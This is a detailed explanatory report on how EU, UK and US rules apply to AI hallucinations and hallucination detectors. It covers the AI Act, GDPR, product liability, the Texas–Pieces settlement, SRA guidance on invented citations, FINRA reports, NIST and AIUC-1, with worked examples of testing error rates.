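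Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when they were shown ChatGPT suggestions containing deliberate errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A deployer can learn more by planting known errors in a small share of test cases and measuring how many its reviewers catch, but the Act doesn't require this. The Omnibus also softened the separate duty on AI literacy, so companies must support their staff's training but need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

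Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

A series of confirmed flags could give a deployer that reason, but one unconfirmed flag probably could not, because many flags are false alarms. The deployer therefore needs to decide in advance who reviews flags and how many confirmed errors are too many. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart instead, and recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and an escalation route.

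Article 72 requires providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including after the sale. A detector running on every answer can show that errors cluster around one type of document or began after an update. False alarms can hide a general decline, though, so people still need to read a random sample of answers.

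The Omnibus didn't formally postpone Article 72, but the article applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the classification rules start. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

### Accurate personal data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies when a company's chatbot processes information about identifiable people, whether or not the system is high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data without delay if it is inaccurate given the purpose they use it for.

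The privacy organisation noyb has tested this principle in two complaints against OpenAI. The first, filed in Austria in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block information about the person but could not correct the date. The second, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man whom ChatGPT falsely described as having murdered two of his children. The same answer included true details about him, such as his home town. Regulators had not ruled on either complaint by mid-2025.

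Warning users about errors may not be enough to comply with the accuracy principle in EU data protection law. A task force of European data protection authorities concluded in May 2024 that telling users ChatGPT was unreliable was helpful but not enough to satisfy the principle.

A detector can stop a false statement about a person from reaching a reader if it has a reliable source to check the statement against. It doesn't change the model, so the model may make the same claim again in different words. The Norwegian complaint raises the question of whether blocking false information is enough or the company must also remove it from the model. A company whose assistant answers from customer records has an easier task, because it can correct a wrong record.

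### Liability for defective software

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the new rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and that a substantial update can bring an older product under them. Software now counts as a product, including software that runs on a remote server.

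The manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer took every care. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Running a good hallucination detector therefore helps the manufacturer's defence only if it makes the product safe enough not to be defective.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm. The examples in the table assume that the claimant can prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

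| Example | Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| A medical scribe invents a drug dose and the patient falls seriously ill | Personal injury | Yes |
| A home assistant gives a wrong boiler setting and the house floods | Damage to property | Yes |
| An AI agent acts on an imaginary instruction and deletes family photos | Loss of data | Yes |
| An airline's chatbot misstates a refund rule and a passenger loses the refund | Financial loss only | No |
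| An AI search summary falsely links a shop to fraud and customers leave | Lost sales and reputation | No |

Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It also does not cover pure financial loss from a wrong answer, so a passenger like Jake Moffatt would still need a claim in contract, negligence or consumer law.

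Even when someone is injured, the company may argue that a false answer is information, not a defective product. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in 2021, under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

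The new directive doesn't treat information as a product either, but it does cover the software that generates an answer. A claimant could therefore argue that a program that invents drug doses is itself defective. This argument seems stronger for software sold to handle medical information, where people can reasonably expect protection against such errors, than for a general chatbot that makes one unusual mistake.

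Claimants also get help with proof. If they present enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include detector logs and test results. If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption after an obvious malfunction, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, some of which could come from the AI Act. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

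Six months of logs may therefore be too little, because claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, with an overall limit of ten years after the product went on the market. A company that has deleted its logs by the time it is sued may have no record of what its system produced. Keeping every conversation for ten years would raise privacy problems, but the company can keep test reports, software versions and confirmed incidents well beyond six months without keeping every customer's messages.

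Countries can let manufacturers escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Sweden and Germany plan to keep this defence, and Finland plans not to offer it. The defence would be hard to use for hallucinations because developers have known about them for years.

By June 2026, Hungary was the only member state to have passed a law implementing the directive, according to Jones Day. Ten others, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland, had published drafts. The directive aims for uniform rules, but the drafts differ. For example, Sweden would require a claimant to seek disclosure before relying on the presumption for excessively difficult cases, while Finland would not. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself and has to wait for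 the national law.

### A bank's credit assistant

Suppose a bank buys an assistant that reads loan applicants' payslips and bank statements and recommends whether to lend. The seller is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The system is high-risk because it assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, even though a loan officer makes the final decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes an exception for AI that detects fraud. If the bank instead bought a general chatbot and adapted it for credit assessments, the bank would become the provider. The seller would then have to tell the bank about known limitations and failure modes, unless the seller had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

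An applicant earns €2,400 a month and already repays €300 a month on another loan. The new loan would cost €500 a month, and the bank limits total repayments to 40% of income. The applicant's repayments would total €800, or 33% of income. The assistant counts the existing loan twice and reports its repayments as €600, so it calculates a total of 46% and recommends refusal.

The detector compares the draft with the bank statement and flags the €600 as a contradiction. The loan officer opens the statement, corrects the amount and approves the loan. The table lists the records the bank and the seller should have afterwards.

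| Record | Entry in this case | Duties it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Test report, from before the sale | Error rate, detector's recall and false positive rate, sample sizes | Risk management, accuracy and instructions (9, 15, 13) |
| Versions and settings | The model, prompt, detector and threshold in use that day | Logging and monitoring after sale (12, 72) |
| Flag and evidence | "€600", a score of 0.91 and the line of the statement that shows €300 | Logging and oversight (12, 14) |
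| Review | The officer's name, the time, the correction and the decision | Oversight and deployer's duties (14, 26) |
| Follow-up | Confirmed error, report to the seller and the seller's repair | Deployer's duties and monitoring after sale (26, 72) |

The review entry matters most if someone later questions the decision. Without it, the log would show that the detector found the error but not that anybody corrected it. The officer should also record why a flag was wrong, since the seller needs those cases to reduce false alarms.

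The detector checks only the claims in the draft, so the same records would show no problem if the assistant had left out a second salary of €600. To catch omissions, the bank could use ordinary software to list every regular payment into the applicant's account and check that the assessment covers each one. An outdated payslip would cause a different error, which the officer could catch by checking the payslip's date or asking the applicant.

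The bank also needs a way to notice errors that nobody flags. A second officer could check 100 unflagged assessments a month against the full files. Suppose the seller's instructions give an error rate of 1%, and the bank investigates whenever the officer finds four or more errors. If the true rate is 1%, chance would trigger an investigation in about 2% of months. If the rate had risen to 5%, each monthly review would have about a 74% chance of triggering one.

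Banks can meet the Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, and they keep the logs with the documents they already maintain under that law. The bank must still tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide on their loans. If the false €600 stays in an applicant's file, the applicant can have it corrected under the GDPR, regardless of the AI Act's 2027 date. The Product Liability Directive would not help an applicant wrongly refused a loan, because the loss is purely financial.

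## The Texas settlement on advertised error rates and the duties of regulated professions

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate those systems are. In the United States, a state can already challenge an advertised error rate under ordinary consumer law. Texas did so in a case it settled in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' care in their electronic records.

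### What Pieces advertised and what it agreed to

Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, Healthcare Dive reported. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product.

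Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its advertised error rate was accurate. No court tested the figure, so the case does not establish how often the software hallucinated.

Pieces settled by signing an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise to the state, and paid no penalty. When Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must disclose what the metric means and how it was calculated. It must also tell hospitals about its products' known limitations and about misuses that could increase the risk of wrong output or harm to patients. The agreement lasts five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state can end it after one year on request.

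Under Texas law (Public.Law, *Tex. Bus. and Com. Code Section 17.58*), a company that signs such an assurance does not admit a past violation. But if the company later breaks its promise, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, which is enough to prove the state's case unless the company rebuts it. Patients and hospitals keep their own rights to sue.

The agreement sets no maximum error rate. It is useful mainly because it makes Pieces explain its advertised error rate, which a hospital can do little with otherwise. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the rate of 1 in 100,000 is per summary, it allows up to 54 summaries with a critical error. If it is per claim, and each summary makes 30 claims, it allows up to 1,620 critical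 errors. The definition of "critical" could matter just as much, since changing a reviewer's instructions multiplied the error count by more than eight in the audit of medical scribes.

In the Tortus study of AI-written notes, about 0.65% of sentences contained a major hallucination, which is 650 times the rate that Pieces advertised. This suggests that a rate as low as the advertised one needs strong evidence, but it doesn't disprove the Pieces figure, because the Tortus study covered a different task and included some poor prompts.

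### How much testing a rate of 1 in 100,000 needs

Imagine that reviewers check n summaries chosen at random and find no critical errors. If the true rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the vendor needs n to be so large that a product with exactly that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.00001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 299,600.

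A handy approximation is 3/p, or 300,000. The same formula gave the 299 answers that a provider needs to support a 1% limit.

Finding an error doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the number of summaries that the vendor has to check.

| Critical errors found | Summaries needed to support "below 1 in 100,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299,600 |
| 1 | 474,400 |
| 2 | 629,600 |
| 3 | 775,400 |

A product can easily fail the zero-error test even if its true error rate is as low as advertised. One with a rate of 1 in 200,000 would pass only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in a million would pass 74% of the time.

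At ten minutes per summary, comparing 300,000 summaries with patients' records would take a clinician 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Pieces had produced more than enough summaries for such a test, but they are evidence of accuracy only if someone checks them. Complaints from hospitals would not replace the test, because they include only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. The figure of 300,000 also assumes that reviewers catch every critical error. If they catch only half, the vendor needs about 600,000 summaries.

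If a detector flagged 1% of the 300,000 summaries, clinicians would have only 3,000 to read. The result would then depend on the detector's recall for critical errors, which is hard to measure when such errors are so rare. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, collecting 100 real critical errors would take about ten million summaries, nearly twice as many as Pieces had produced. The vendor would have to test the detector on planted errors instead, and it may detect those better than the model's own mistakes.

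More modest claims are practical to verify. Checking 3,000 summaries without finding a critical error takes about 500 hours and supports a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries contain one. A hospital could therefore ask any vendor how many summaries people checked, who checked them, and how many errors they found.

### Solicitors and the duty to check

Better disclosure helps a hospital choose software, but the clinician still has to catch the errors in each patient's summary. Regulators of lawyers and brokers similarly hold the professional responsible for checking the output, whatever the vendor promised.

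The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance *Effective supervision* on 12 June 2026, according to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026). In a short section on AI, the SRA asks firms to give AI-assisted work "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". An authorised person, such as a solicitor, must keep ultimate responsibility for that work.

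The guidance adds no rules to the binding duties in the SRA's codes of conduct. Under the codes, solicitors are accountable for work they carry out through others and must supervise it effectively. They must also provide a competent service and not mislead a court.

How much a supervisor should read depends on the risk. For standardised, low-risk work, the SRA accepts that a small sample may be enough, if it includes work the junior colleague did not ask the supervisor to look at. The same reasoning applies to a hallucination detector, because a solicitor who reads only the passages it flags will not find out what it misses.

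One of the guidance's fictional case studies describes an error that a hallucination detector would probably miss. A firm advises home buyers from a template that summarises a developer's standard lease. The developer changes the lease, but nobody updates the template, and the firm sends out letters with wrong advice for more than five years. The supervising partner never samples the work, and the firm receives a £15,000 fine. If an AI tool had written those letters from the template, every claim in them could have been grounded in it.

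Sampling is harder to justify for documents that go to court. In its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026), the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) tells solicitors to be sure that all the cases they cite are genuine and relevant, have a verifiable citation and advance the argument. If a document cites 20 cases and one is invented, checking five at random will find it only a quarter of the time.

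The notice relies heavily on *Ayinde*, a High Court judgment from June 2025 on two cases. In one, a solicitor and a barrister faced an application to make them pay wasted legal costs, and the court referred both to their regulators. The judges thought a referral was likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court, whether or not AI produced them, and the lawyer may also be in contempt of court. Blaming the AI is no defence, so a lawyer who relied on a good detector without reading the cases would be in a weak position.

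The SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Gazette. Some investigations were still open, and some reports concerned supervision or confidentiality, so the number of lawyers whom courts or regulators have punished for invented citations could be much lower.

Large firms make these mistakes too. In 2026, Pinsent Masons drew criticism for giving a court references that contained AI hallucinations. According to Chambers, the firm then used AI to write a letter explaining the errors, and the letter was also wrong. Pinsent Masons reported itself to the SRA. The second mistake is more worrying because by then the firm knew that its AI output needed checking.

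### What a citation lookup catches

A program can extract every case name and citation from a draft and look them up in a legal database without using a language model. This clearly shows whether each case exists, but not what the court decided.

In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, the second case in the *Ayinde* judgment, the solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with the help of AI. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. Many of the other 27 cases did not contain the words quoted from them, or did not support the point they were cited for. Checking only whether each case existed would have caught the 18 but missed the errors in the others.

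| Problem in the draft | Does a lookup catch it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Yes | Nothing further |
| An invented name has a real case's citation | Only if the program compares the names | Opening the case |
| The case is real but the quotation is invented | No | Searching the judgment for the quoted words |
| The case is real but does not support the argument | No | Reading the relevant part of the judgment |
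| A later court has overruled the case | No | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a case |
| The draft leaves out an important case against the client | No | Separate legal research |

The last problem is an omission rather than a hallucination, but it can still breach a solicitor's duties. The SRA's code requires solicitors to tell the court about relevant cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome.

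Lookups also raise false alarms, which can happen when a genuine case is missing from the database or the lawyer has mistyped its number. These are usually quick to resolve and much less serious than a referral to the regulator.

Judge models and NLI classifiers can compare a lawyer's description of a case with the judgment itself, which makes them more useful than a lookup for detecting misdescribed cases. But a court may set out one party's argument over several pages and then reject it, so a detector could find the cited proposition in the text and pass it even though the court decided the opposite. A detector that cuts off long documents may never reach the decision. A lawyer still has to read the judgments in the cases that an argument depends on.

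### Brokers and FINRA's oversight reports

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, published its latest annual oversight report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

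The new report identifies AI agents as an emerging risk, partly because they can compound hallucinated errors. If an agent has an independent 2% chance of hallucinating at each of ten steps, the chance of at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. An invented price in the second step can also affect every later step.

FINRA suggests giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems and none to trading, payments or account changes. It also suggests detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. Most of these measures limit the damage from a hallucination without detecting it. Without trading access, an agent cannot trade on an invented price, but it can still put that price in a report to a broker.

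The *GenAI* chapter of the previous year's FINRA report defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. It warns that a wrong interpretation of a rule, or wrong data about a client or the market, can affect decisions. It says firms "may want to consider" testing a model's accuracy, storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used, and having people check regularly for errors.

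These suggestions are not binding, but Rule 3110 requires every member firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that fits its business. FINRA's rules on communications, record-keeping and fair dealing also apply equally whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* notes that the 2026 report created no new rules but indicated what FINRA's examinations would focus on. A firm does not break a rule merely by having no hallucination detector, but if it sends out AI summaries that nobody has tested or sampled, it may struggle to show an examiner that its supervision is reasonable.

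Summarising documents and extracting information from them is the most common use of generative AI among FINRA's members. A broker might ask for a summary of a private credit fund, which lends investors' money to companies. Such funds typically let investors withdraw about 5% of shares each quarter. If the summary states that investors can withdraw at any time and the broker repeats this to a customer, the firm may have broken the binding rules. A detector could catch the error by comparing the summary with the fund's documents.

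### Two voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls hallucination "confabulation". Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024) lists confabulation among twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software.

NIST's definition covers false content that a system presents confidently. It also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something the system wrote earlier in the same exchange. A detector that only compares each answer with a source could miss such a contradiction. If the bank's assistant tells a customer that the closing fee is $25 and later says closing is free, the system would have to compare the two answers, or check the second one properly against the fee schedule, to catch the problem.

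The profile also warns that a system may invent reasoning or citations that seem to justify a wrong answer, which can mislead people further. NIST suggests that organisations verify the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during monitoring, and advises against judging performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. These suggestions for managing risk have no pass mark or certificate, and NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring them.

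AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), offers a certificate. The standard is voluntary, though a customer could require it in a contract. According to Prediction Guard, which sells groundedness checks, one of the standard's controls calls for "code or configuration showing groundedness validation". A working HaluGate installation would be an obvious example of such evidence.

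The standard also requires a company to document what it will do if hallucinated output causes customers substantial financial loss, and to name the people responsible, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. With such a plan, an airline would know in advance who decides whether to honour a refund that its chatbot invented.

Before certification, AIUC tests the system for hallucinations and other failures, and then an auditor examines the company's evidence, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. How much the auditor can conclude depends on the kind of evidence.

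| Evidence | What an auditor could conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Code or configuration | The company had set up a check when the auditor looked | Whether the check runs on every answer, and how many errors it misses |
| The detector's log | The check ran on the answers in the log | Which answers bypassed it |
| A test with planted errors | The detector's recall on errors of that kind | Its recall on the model's own errors |
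| People's review of randomly chosen delivered answers | The error rate that customers experience, within a margin | Whether the rate will hold after the model or documents change |

Configuration alone is weak evidence, because a company can install HaluGate but set it only to log its findings. Besides proof that the check exists, an auditor should ask what threshold triggers a flag and what action follows.

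To find out whether the check runs on every answer, the auditor should start from the answers customers received, because the detector's log leaves out any that never reached the detector, such as streamed ones. If the auditor picks 300 delivered answers at random and finds a matching check for each, the check probably covers at least 99% of answers.

Measuring recall requires a separate test. If the auditor plants 100 wrong answers and the detector flags 60, its recall on such answers is probably between 50% and 69%. Neither test can show that the sources are correct, so the bank could pass both while its assistant quotes last year's fees from an outdated source.

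The certificate also has limits. Zeltser points out that AIUC accredits its own auditors and that the company applying for certification chooses which one to hire. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the applicant also decides which systems to submit. A bank could certify the assistant that answers questions about fees and leave out the one that assesses loans, and a customer would have to read the certificate's scope to notice.
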